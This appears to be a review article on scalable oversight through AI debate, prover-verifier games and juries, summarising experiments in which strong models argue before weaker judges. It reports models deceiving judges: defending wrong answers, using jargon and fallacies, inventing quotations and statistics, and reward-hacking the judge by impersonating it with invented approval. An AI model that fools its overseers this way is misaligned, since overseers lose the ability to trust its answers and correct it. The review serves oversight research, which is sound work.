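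Hammond and Adam-Day tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o models acted as provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In the best protocols, the verifier questioned one or two provers and was around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone. To estimate the worst case, the researchers ran each test ten times and counted the programs that the verifier misjudged every time. Most protocols reduced that number. But ten runs with provers from the same training can't show what a more determined forger would find, and the researchers warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety.

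### A prover with instructions to deceive

Zhang and colleagues ran a more recent test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. They gave Sonnet the correct answers to 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. Haiku, which wasn't told about the deception, could challenge Sonnet for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, or 9.1%. The difference between 12 and 18 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307).

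This result doesn't bound the worst case, because the researchers tried only two prompts, with one attempt per question, and didn't train Sonnet to fool Haiku or let it test its arguments in advance. If each attempt had an independent 9.1% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts at a question would succeed 61% of the time.

Haiku also did much worse on harder questions, even when Sonnet was trying to answer correctly rather than deceive it. On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers (134 of 417) without getting Sonnet to change them, but only 25% of its correct ones (24 of 96), so Haiku's acceptance was no sign that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may lack the knowledge or tools to check such difficult claims.

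### What the missing opponent would have done

In a debate, the honest debater finds the flaw and the judge only has to check it, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game has to do both. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to consultancy because the verifier never sees the two sides together. The verifier learns what forgeries look like from the sneaky prover's examples during training, but nobody points out the flaw in a new one.

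In theory, a verifier that can ask enough questions doesn't need an opponent to challenge the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the original game, in which the prover sends one message, can settle only questions in NP. A verifier that can question a single prover over many rounds can settle everything in PSPACE, the same class as debate. It can settle still more by cross-examining two provers that can't communicate with each other. These results assume provers with unlimited computing power and a verifier that asks the right questions.

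In the programming experiment, the debate judge at first rejected too many correct programs. Hammond and Adam-Day traced this to their training method, which kept only the examples the judge had got right and so reinforced its early tendency to reject. After they replaced some of the judge's verdicts with the true answers during training, debate did particularly well on their worst-case measure.

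One advantage of having no opponent is that nobody can talk the verifier out of accepting a correct solution. But these games need questions with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers, while debate can train on questions that nobody can answer. An overseer who used a trained verifier on such questions would have to hope that its training carried over. Kirchner and colleagues did not test this, because they trained and tested their models on the same kind of mathematics problem.

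## Whether judges recognise a correct refutation

An honest debater can clearly explain the flaw in a false argument and still lose. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and his co-authors read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong side. Twelve were about logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't use it.

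The other 12 debates, on general-knowledge questions, went wrong for more varied reasons. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In two, the dishonest debater drew an inattentive judge towards only part of the question. Only one of the 24 debates required outside information that the judge couldn't get. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often judges miss a refutation, but it suggests that they can fail to recognise a correct one.

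Nobody had trained these debaters to exploit the judge. Researchers have run experiments with untrained debaters since 2022 and found that debate's benefit depends heavily on what the judge can check.

### Quotations from a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* recounts the first results, from 2022, when Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text.

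Debate did better when only the debaters could read the whole text, a set-up that Arnesen and colleagues later adopted. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and Akbir Khan and colleagues tested it with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both studies, judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In Khan's study, people were better judges than language models.

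In debates about a text, software can keep quoted evidence verifiable by comparing each quotation with the text and showing the judge which ones match. A dishonest debater can still quote an ambiguous line and leave out the sentence that explains it, but the honest debater can protect the judge by quoting that sentence.

The protection depends on the honest debater choosing the right passage. Khan and colleagues found that most wrong verdicts in debate resulted from poor performance by the debater defending the correct answer, who mainly erred in choosing quotations. Michael and colleagues found that judges sometimes missed a clear argument from the honest debater or ended the debate too early. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the first round, or after changing their minds, before ending the debate.

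Some of debate's benefit may have come from finding evidence rather than testing arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, judges did not consistently do better with debate than alone when there was no hidden text.

### People who already have an opinion

Human judges often start with a belief about the answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, then answered again. The advisers had reference sources to cite. The researchers ran 448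 sessions of debate, with two advisers, and 448 of consultancy, with one. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half of the time.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Judges with mainstream views were right 15 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

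In the consultancy sessions, a single AI was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer, but it often succeeded with the wrong one too. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Adding an opponent reduced this second kind of switch among judges with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

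*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had almost 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models, with no opponent to challenge the models' false statements. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive worked largely by getting them to present more information, but they also made the models' statements less accurate.

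Carro's second study of debate, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had 507 participants across five experiments. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect their judgment.

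Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, a change well within chance. The debate group happened to start much lower, so guessing at random the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The debate percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The study therefore supports Rahman and colleagues' finding that debate helps people, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

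Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of verdicts were right after the debate. When judges reported at least 85% confidence, 75% of their verdicts were right, but these made up only about a quarter of the total. An overseer could use the confident verdicts and discard the rest, as long as dishonest debaters have not learned to make judges confident.

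### Judges that check and judges that agree

AI judges can fail to check a refutation at all. Elasky and colleagues found that this happened often in two of the five model pairings they tested. In each pairing, a stronger model wrote a solution, an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem, so it did not need to rely on either side's account of the facts.

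The judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Ordinary accuracy can overstate the ability of a judge that accepts every solution. In one consultancy pairing, the judge did this and was right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

The table also shows how often judges worked through the problem themselves, counting only cases in which they reached the right verdict.

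| Stronger model / judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, in points | Judge verified in consultancy | Judge verified in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B (programming) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash (logic) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 (logic) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B (programming) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (programming) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

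The last two changes could be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic had no advantage over the judge. In the other three, debate made judges 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to approve a wrong solution and had little effect on how often they rejected a correct one. The gain in the top row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94–99% of the time. The critics could often settle the dispute at once by giving an input on which the program failed, without the further turns that debate theory relies on to narrow it. More turns may matter when the flaw is harder to locate, or when debaters train against the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that, with trained debaters, a rebuttal turn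 partly made up for a weaker judge.

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics and reported that debate beat consultancy in five of eight pairings. In one of the new successes, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but it scored 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument. Debate beat consultancy there because the consultant's explanations misled the judge.

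In the update, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified correctly) for the larger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which explains some of the drop. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, even though they had told it to check both sides.

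This matters more if the critic has a reason to lie. In this study, the critic could choose to agree or disagree, and nobody rewarded it for winning. One commenter objected that the design was a grader with extra help, not adversarial debate. The results show that a judge can benefit from a sound refutation, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can resist a false one.

On the factual questions in Carro's second study, debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. Most of the larger models could probably answer the questions correctly without the debate, so it gave them little new information and could still mislead them.

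The researchers then instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt either a true or a false general belief about each subject. After reading the same debates, judges with the true belief improved from 91.4% to 93.4%, while those with the false belief fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The model may have been playing a role instead of weighing evidence, because the instructions told it to answer from its assigned perspective, although they also told it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough.

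### Persuasive techniques with almost the same facts

A debater may also win by changing how it presents the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories whose culprits were known. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers told both to use only facts from the story. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal with one of four techniques:

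- repeating an early piece of information to anchor the judge's opinion
- making the argument longer
- including logical fallacies
- using professional-sounding jargon

Each technique appeared sometimes on the side accusing the culprit and sometimes on the other side, which separated the effect of the technique from the effect of being right. Each of 369 participants read one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

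On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater's win rate was therefore about 17 points higher when it used a technique than when its opponent did. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment was too small to show which techniques worked.

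The longer arguments included an extra supporting reason, so the facts were not held completely constant. The researchers also tested each argument on six language models and kept it only if it moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Ordinary arguments picked at random might have a smaller effect, though a dishonest debater could select arguments the same way.

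A more important limit for debate is that the opponent couldn't respond to the altered argument. Liu and colleagues left the other side's speeches unchanged, so its rebuttal still answered the original version, which didn't have the added fallacies or jargon. An opponent that saw the new version might have pointed out the fallacies or jargon, and there is some evidence that this would help. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used a technique, and they chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

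Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version, so the comparison is between two stories and two others. The culprits in one pair may have been easier to identify.

What participants paid attention to may matter more. Among those who explained their verdicts, participants who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But people who are better at solving mysteries may look for physical evidence anyway, so telling everyone to look for it might not improve accuracy as much.

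### When a few fact-checks make verdicts worse

A small experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 suggests that giving the judge a way to check facts can backfire. The experimenter had a language model write page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B were given a description and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge, either another copy or a much smaller 8B model, was not given the description. Before deciding, it could query a fact-checking model, called the oracle, about whether the description supported particular statements from the debate.

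| Fact-checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

With the larger judge, two fact-checks raised the dishonest side's wins from 6 to 30 out of 318 debates. The experimenter read the debates in which fact-checking had made a correct verdict wrong and found two causes.

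About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes began with a misleading answer from the oracle. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said that the government had paid but didn't mention whether there was a dispute. The oracle replied "no" when it should have replied that the text did not address this, and the judge stopped trusting the honest debater.

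In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge picked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly concluded that the debater was right about the whole question. A more accurate oracle wouldn't prevent this, because the oracle's answers were already correct. A dishonest debater could deliberately cause such mistakes by filling its speeches with true statements that are easy to confirm.

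The judge chose what to check from everything the debaters had said, whereas in the debates that Irving and colleagues designed, the debaters narrow their dispute to a single claim for the judge to check. A true answer about a side issue didn't show who was right, and a single wrong answer could discredit an honest debater.

There were no dishonest wins with 20 fact-checks, but the experimenter ran only 39 debates with that many. At the original rate of 1.9%, fewer than one dishonest win would be expected in 39 debates. The result shows that the damage from one or two checks need not persist when more are added, but not that 20 checks are better than none.

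### Whether more judges would help

If judges make different mistakes, a jury can correct them. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how majority voting changes accuracy when every judge has the same chance of being right and errs independently of the others.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 97% |
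| 60% | 65% | 71% |
| 30% | 22% | 13% |

A dishonest debater would aim for the case in the bottom row. If the debater finds an argument that misleads 70% of judges, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata raised a similar concern in 2026 theoretical work that Carro's team summarises. They showed that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested that diverse juries might reduce the risk. They also argued that juries have to withstand the worst claims an opponent could steer a debate towards, and predicted that a larger jury would not help if its members shared the same bias.

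Tests on AI juries support that prediction. *SLMJury* (2026) compared how well small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right only slightly more often than the best single judge (89.61% versus 89.55%), because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. In Carro's second study, increasing the number of AI judges from three to seven produced no significant improvement either.

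Letting AI judges discuss a case could make them less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. With seven judges from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different personas, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. The researchers did not test voting by diverse AI juries.

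Carro's team reported that voting gave the largest improvement among human judges, raising accuracy from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Much of that improvement came from the low starting point. Individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so combining their votes added only about one point. Giving confident judges more weight brought accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among judges added nothing.

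Kovařík and Carey had pointed out two other problems that a jury might not solve. A debater could try to bribe or threaten a judge, which only requires the judge to believe the promise or threat. They also suggested that a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, because a more random verdict improves its chances. A jury could average out some of the confusion if it differs between judges, but not if every judge gets confused at the same point.

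### How much the debaters could invent

Most of these experiments restricted fabrication, or gave the debaters little reason to attempt it.

| Experiment | What the debaters argued from | Opportunity to invent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | A story hidden from the judge | They could make false claims, but not pass off false quotations as genuine |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources supplied by the researchers | Advisers had to cite the sources, but could misrepresent them |
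| Elasky and colleagues | A problem that the judge could also see | Critics could invent objections, but had no assigned side to defend |
| Carro's team | The models' own knowledge | The description of the debates mentions no check on factual claims |
| Liu and colleagues | The facts of a detective story | The researchers told debaters not to fabricate facts |
| Forum experiment | A description hidden from the judge | Debaters could invent facts, which the judge could sometimes check |

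The forum experiment came closest to letting debaters fabricate freely, since the judge had no prior knowledge of the fictional worlds. Yet the larger judge was right 98% of the time without any fact-checks. One possible reason is that the dishonest debaters fabricated little. In the one exchange the experimenter published, about whether a blockade had strengthened a country's economy, the honest debater cited a rise in iron production. The dishonest debater could have denied the rise or made up a famine, but it accepted the figure and called it misleading.

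The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that judges can detect invented evidence. The experiments Carro led have a similar limit, because debaters free to invent facts may rarely have done so. A model trained to be honest may argue for a wrong answer when told to, but still avoid forging a document to support that answer.

A judge can avoid some fabricated evidence by refusing anything it can't check. In their training experiments, Kenton and colleagues warn the judge that Alice might cite mathematical results that don't exist. If her solution relies on an advanced result from elsewhere, she must prove that result or lose. This rule works in mathematics, where an honest Alice can often supply the proof. In a dispute about a drug trial, it would exclude a genuine trial as well as an invented one.

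To measure the effect of fabrication directly, researchers could repeat the hidden-story debates with and without the quotation check, telling the dishonest debater that it may forge passages. Without the check, the honest debater would have to show a judge who hadn't read the story which of two contradictory quotations was false. Researchers could also vary the number of passages the judge can look up, to measure how much checking is needed to make up for easy forgery.

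## Debaters trained to win over a fixed judge

Hardly any of the debaters in those experiments had practised on their judge. Training gives debaters that practice, so it is a harder test of debate. If one in 1,000 of a model's arguments contains a trick that fools the judge, the model needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce one. Every time the trick wins, reinforcement learning makes it more common, while a fixed judge does not learn from its mistake. Once half of the model's arguments contain the trick, the model needs only two attempts on average. Sound arguments become easier to produce in the same way, so training favours whichever kind wins more often.

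Which trick a model learns first depends partly on what it already does. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, planted worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket, in a small model's training data, then trained the model on mathematics problems against AI judges. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited such an answer, it began with the one that had the highest product of two rates: how often the model gave the answer and how often the judge accepted it. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and works 60% of the time therefore ranks above one that appears in 1% and works 90% of the time. The model exploited the judge only on hard problems, where it had few correct answers to earn rewards with, and these are the problems on which overseers most need help.

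### Approval without accuracy

Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing its task any better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can cause it even when nobody intends it. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a second model that learns to predict what people will approve of.

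Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they tried one reward based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and another based on people's verdicts on similar answers. They rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because the people in their pilot study relied on a few simple tests. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

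| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more accurate than before. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

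The question-answering models invented evidence both before and after training, but training made the inventions more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The evaluators had the passage on the screen and could have looked for the figures, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Most people can't read that much in three minutes, so the fabrication was hard to catch.

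### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They never updated the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge.

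They compared four sources of reward:

- the judge's verdict on Alice's solution alone, which served as the baseline
- its verdict after Bob had criticised the solution
- its verdict after Bob's criticism and a rebuttal from Alice
- the reference answers, with no judge, to show how much the model could have learned

One model played both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role. Both could reason privately before writing.

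To measure the quality of the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP counts the correct solutions that the judge accepts, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it accepts, and FN the correct ones it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

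For example, suppose 75 of Alice's 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.73. If Alice learns to get 20 of the wrong ones accepted, the MCC falls to 0.19. Her average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although her solutions are no better. She also has less incentive to be right, because a correct solution is now accepted only 13 percentage points more often than a wrong one, down from 73.

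This happened in the baseline. Alice's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and her accuracy peaked and then declined.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, Alice alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge, debate with Bob | 74.7% | Accuracy held |
| Reference answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the reference answers. That percentage is imprecise, because the gap is less than five points and the researchers trained on the reference answers only once. The decline after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked in order to stop training then.

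One problem from the baseline runs shows how Alice won with wrong answers. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. At lunch, letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters? Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes next, so she counted only the possible subsets of the first seven letters that remain, which gives 2^7 = 128. But letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all the subsets gives the correct total of 704.

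Alice filled the rest of her solution with invented approval, including the remark "Bob can't find flaws," although this version had no Bob. The judge accepted her answer. By 30% of the way through training, Alice was impersonating the judge or Bob about 90% of the time. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With a real Bob, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer. In one debate, Alice's answer assumed that three positive numbers with a product of 1 could satisfy the problem's conditions and add up to about 3.62. Bob objected that no such numbers existed, which reduced a long calculation to a claim the judge could check. The judge worked out that all three numbers would have to be equal, so each would be 1 and their sum would be 3.

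Some of the delay in hacking may simply be due to slower learning. To keep training with two players stable, Kenton and colleagues made each update a quarter of the usual size, and only half of the training examples taught Alice to write solutions. This could postpone hacking as well as progress, though it wouldn't by itself explain the higher peak.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, hacking happened faster. Making Alice write in short, numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made it decline more steeply.

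The researchers also found that persuasion carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When they cut the training data to a fifth of its size, training on reference answers lost much more of its benefit on new problems than training on the judge's verdicts did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. A model may therefore need to discover a trick only once to use it on many questions.

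### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Alice hacked it quickly when she was alone. Debate with Bob did better, but Bob now relied on bluffs, such as inventing quotations from Alice's solution and claiming that she had misread the problem. The judge often accepted these claims. It could have caught the false quotations by checking the solution, but it didn't. Software that compares quotations with the text, as in the hidden-story debates, would have blocked the invented quotations.

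Letting Alice reply to Bob improved both the judge's MCC and her accuracy, which nearly reached the level of a two-turn debate before the stronger judge. Alice also resorted to capital letters and accusations in her replies, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Preliminary tests with the stronger judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal.

In another test, the researchers told Alice to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. When they also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors, but Alice still improved about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in training might not stop so easily.

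### When the critic wins by writing more

All these results depend on limiting Bob's criticism and Alice's rebuttal to 50, 100 or 150 words each. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues report in a blog post that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Alice loses whether she is right or wrong, her reward no longer trains her to get the mathematics right.

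They concluded that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players. An opponent stopped Alice from hacking the judge, but the opponent also had to be restrained.

A word limit restricts how much a critic can say, but it doesn't separate honest critics from dishonest ones, because an extra word carries the same penalty whether the criticism is true or false. The limit helps only if a real flaw takes fewer words to explain than a persuasive false one. That was often the case in these problems, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Bob's limit could then keep him from exposing the flaw in Alice's solution, which has no word limit.

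Bob also had other ways to hack the judge within the limits. With 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. Early in training, he often admitted that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, even though his standard instructions told him to confirm correct solutions and called misleading the judge a failure of his role. He behaved the same way when told to argue against every solution, because the reward was the same.

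Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob, the critic, may lie. They compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of guilt, and they keep only Alice's first answer after training. But Bob's lies still affect that answer if the judge believes them. Since one model plays both roles, it also learns to bluff as Bob while it learns to solve problems as Alice.

Choosing a word limit is also difficult, because an overseer without reference answers couldn't tell whether a limit of 50 or 500 words had made the judge accurate again. The overseer could see that Bob was winning almost every debate, but not how many of those wins he deserved.

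Rewarding the critic for telling the truth didn't solve the problem either. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to judge solutions well when trained with the reference answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments changed them too rarely.

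### A critic that attacked correct solutions

A similar experiment, posted on an online forum in 2026, gave the critic more room to write. Two copies of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B debated mathematics problems before the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The solutions became more accurate during training, and they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply.

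Training debaters to win over a fixed judge can improve their solutions even if the judge is bad. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones, a correct solution is 2.5 times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Forum experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Problems | Contest problems that the model often got wrong | An easier public collection, MATH |
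| Limit on criticism | 50–150 words | 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words |
| Last speaker | Bob, or Alice if there is a rebuttal | Always the critic |

The model's starting skill may explain part of the contrast. According to Kenton and colleagues, Qwen had largely mastered the MATH problems before training. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and must raise false objections to win more. If 65% are correct, the critic can win up to 35% that way. Bob therefore had more to gain from looking for mistakes on the harder problems, though he also learned to bluff.

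The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. The forum results also come from a single random seed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews both experiments and calls preventing judge exploitation an open challenge.

### Selecting arguments instead of training a model

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper test that leaves the model unchanged. For each question, it generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each criticism. It then calculated what would happen if each side could draw several options and use the one the judge liked best. If a side draws *n* times from a pool of *N*, with replacement, the chance of ending up with the option ranked *k*th from the bottom is

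(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With ten draws from 50 solutions, the judge's favourite comes up 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. Like training, selection therefore makes whatever persuades the judge more common.

When Arcadia selected solutions by the judge's approval alone, accuracy fell on programming problems and formal proofs but rose by about 20 percentage points on visual puzzles. Adding a critic counteracted the hacking of the judge in programming and proofs. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

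An ordinary critic did about as well as one optimised by selecting the most effective criticisms. This seems to conflict with the Google DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a critic that didn't learn did no better than the baseline. One possible reason is that selection treats each question separately, so it can't produce a trick that works on every question, like Alice's invented approval. An ordinary critic may be enough until such tricks appear. Arcadia's test also used only 28 questions and judges that answered without reasoning, and its main results were too noisy to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

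### Early self-play on hidden stories

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. They had a small Llama model debate copies of itself about the hidden stories. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in its side. After training, it won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31%. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though it stayed fixed while the debaters trained. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such gain.

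The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speeches repeated ones from their first. The debaters' improvements carried over almost perfectly to a judge they hadn't trained with, but the consultants' improvements carried over only partly, which suggests that consultants had learned the weaknesses of the judge they trained with.

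Judges were right 77% of the time in debates and 68% of the time with a single consultant. When they read speeches for both sides by consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, they were right 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from comparing the evidence for each side and little from refutation. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that unsupported claims look weaker next to well-supported ones. They also point out that if repetition or baseless claims work equally well for true and false answers, rewarding these tactics shouldn't make the judge more accurate.

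### From mathematics to evidence that can be invented

Kenton and colleagues could measure accuracy because their problems had known answers. But mathematics also limits what a dishonest debater can fabricate, because the problem contains everything the judge needs. Bob's false quotations likewise contradicted a text in front of the judge. In a dispute about a drug trial, the judge couldn't verify by calculation that the patients existed.

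The mathematics task was harder than it needed to be because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, not whether her reasoning was. Even after finding a flaw in her reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem to check the answer, which reduces the advantage of having a critic.

Wen and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues used questions from the same collection, so comparing their studies hints at what happens when evidence is easier to invent. Wen and colleagues' models faced no opponent and no check on quotations, and they learned to present more convincing fabrications. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters, who had both, learned to quote more of the text. The studies also differed in their models and judges, so the comparison can't show whether the opponent or the check made the difference. The consultants in the Arnesen study had the check but no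 opponent and didn't learn to quote more, so the check alone was apparently not enough.

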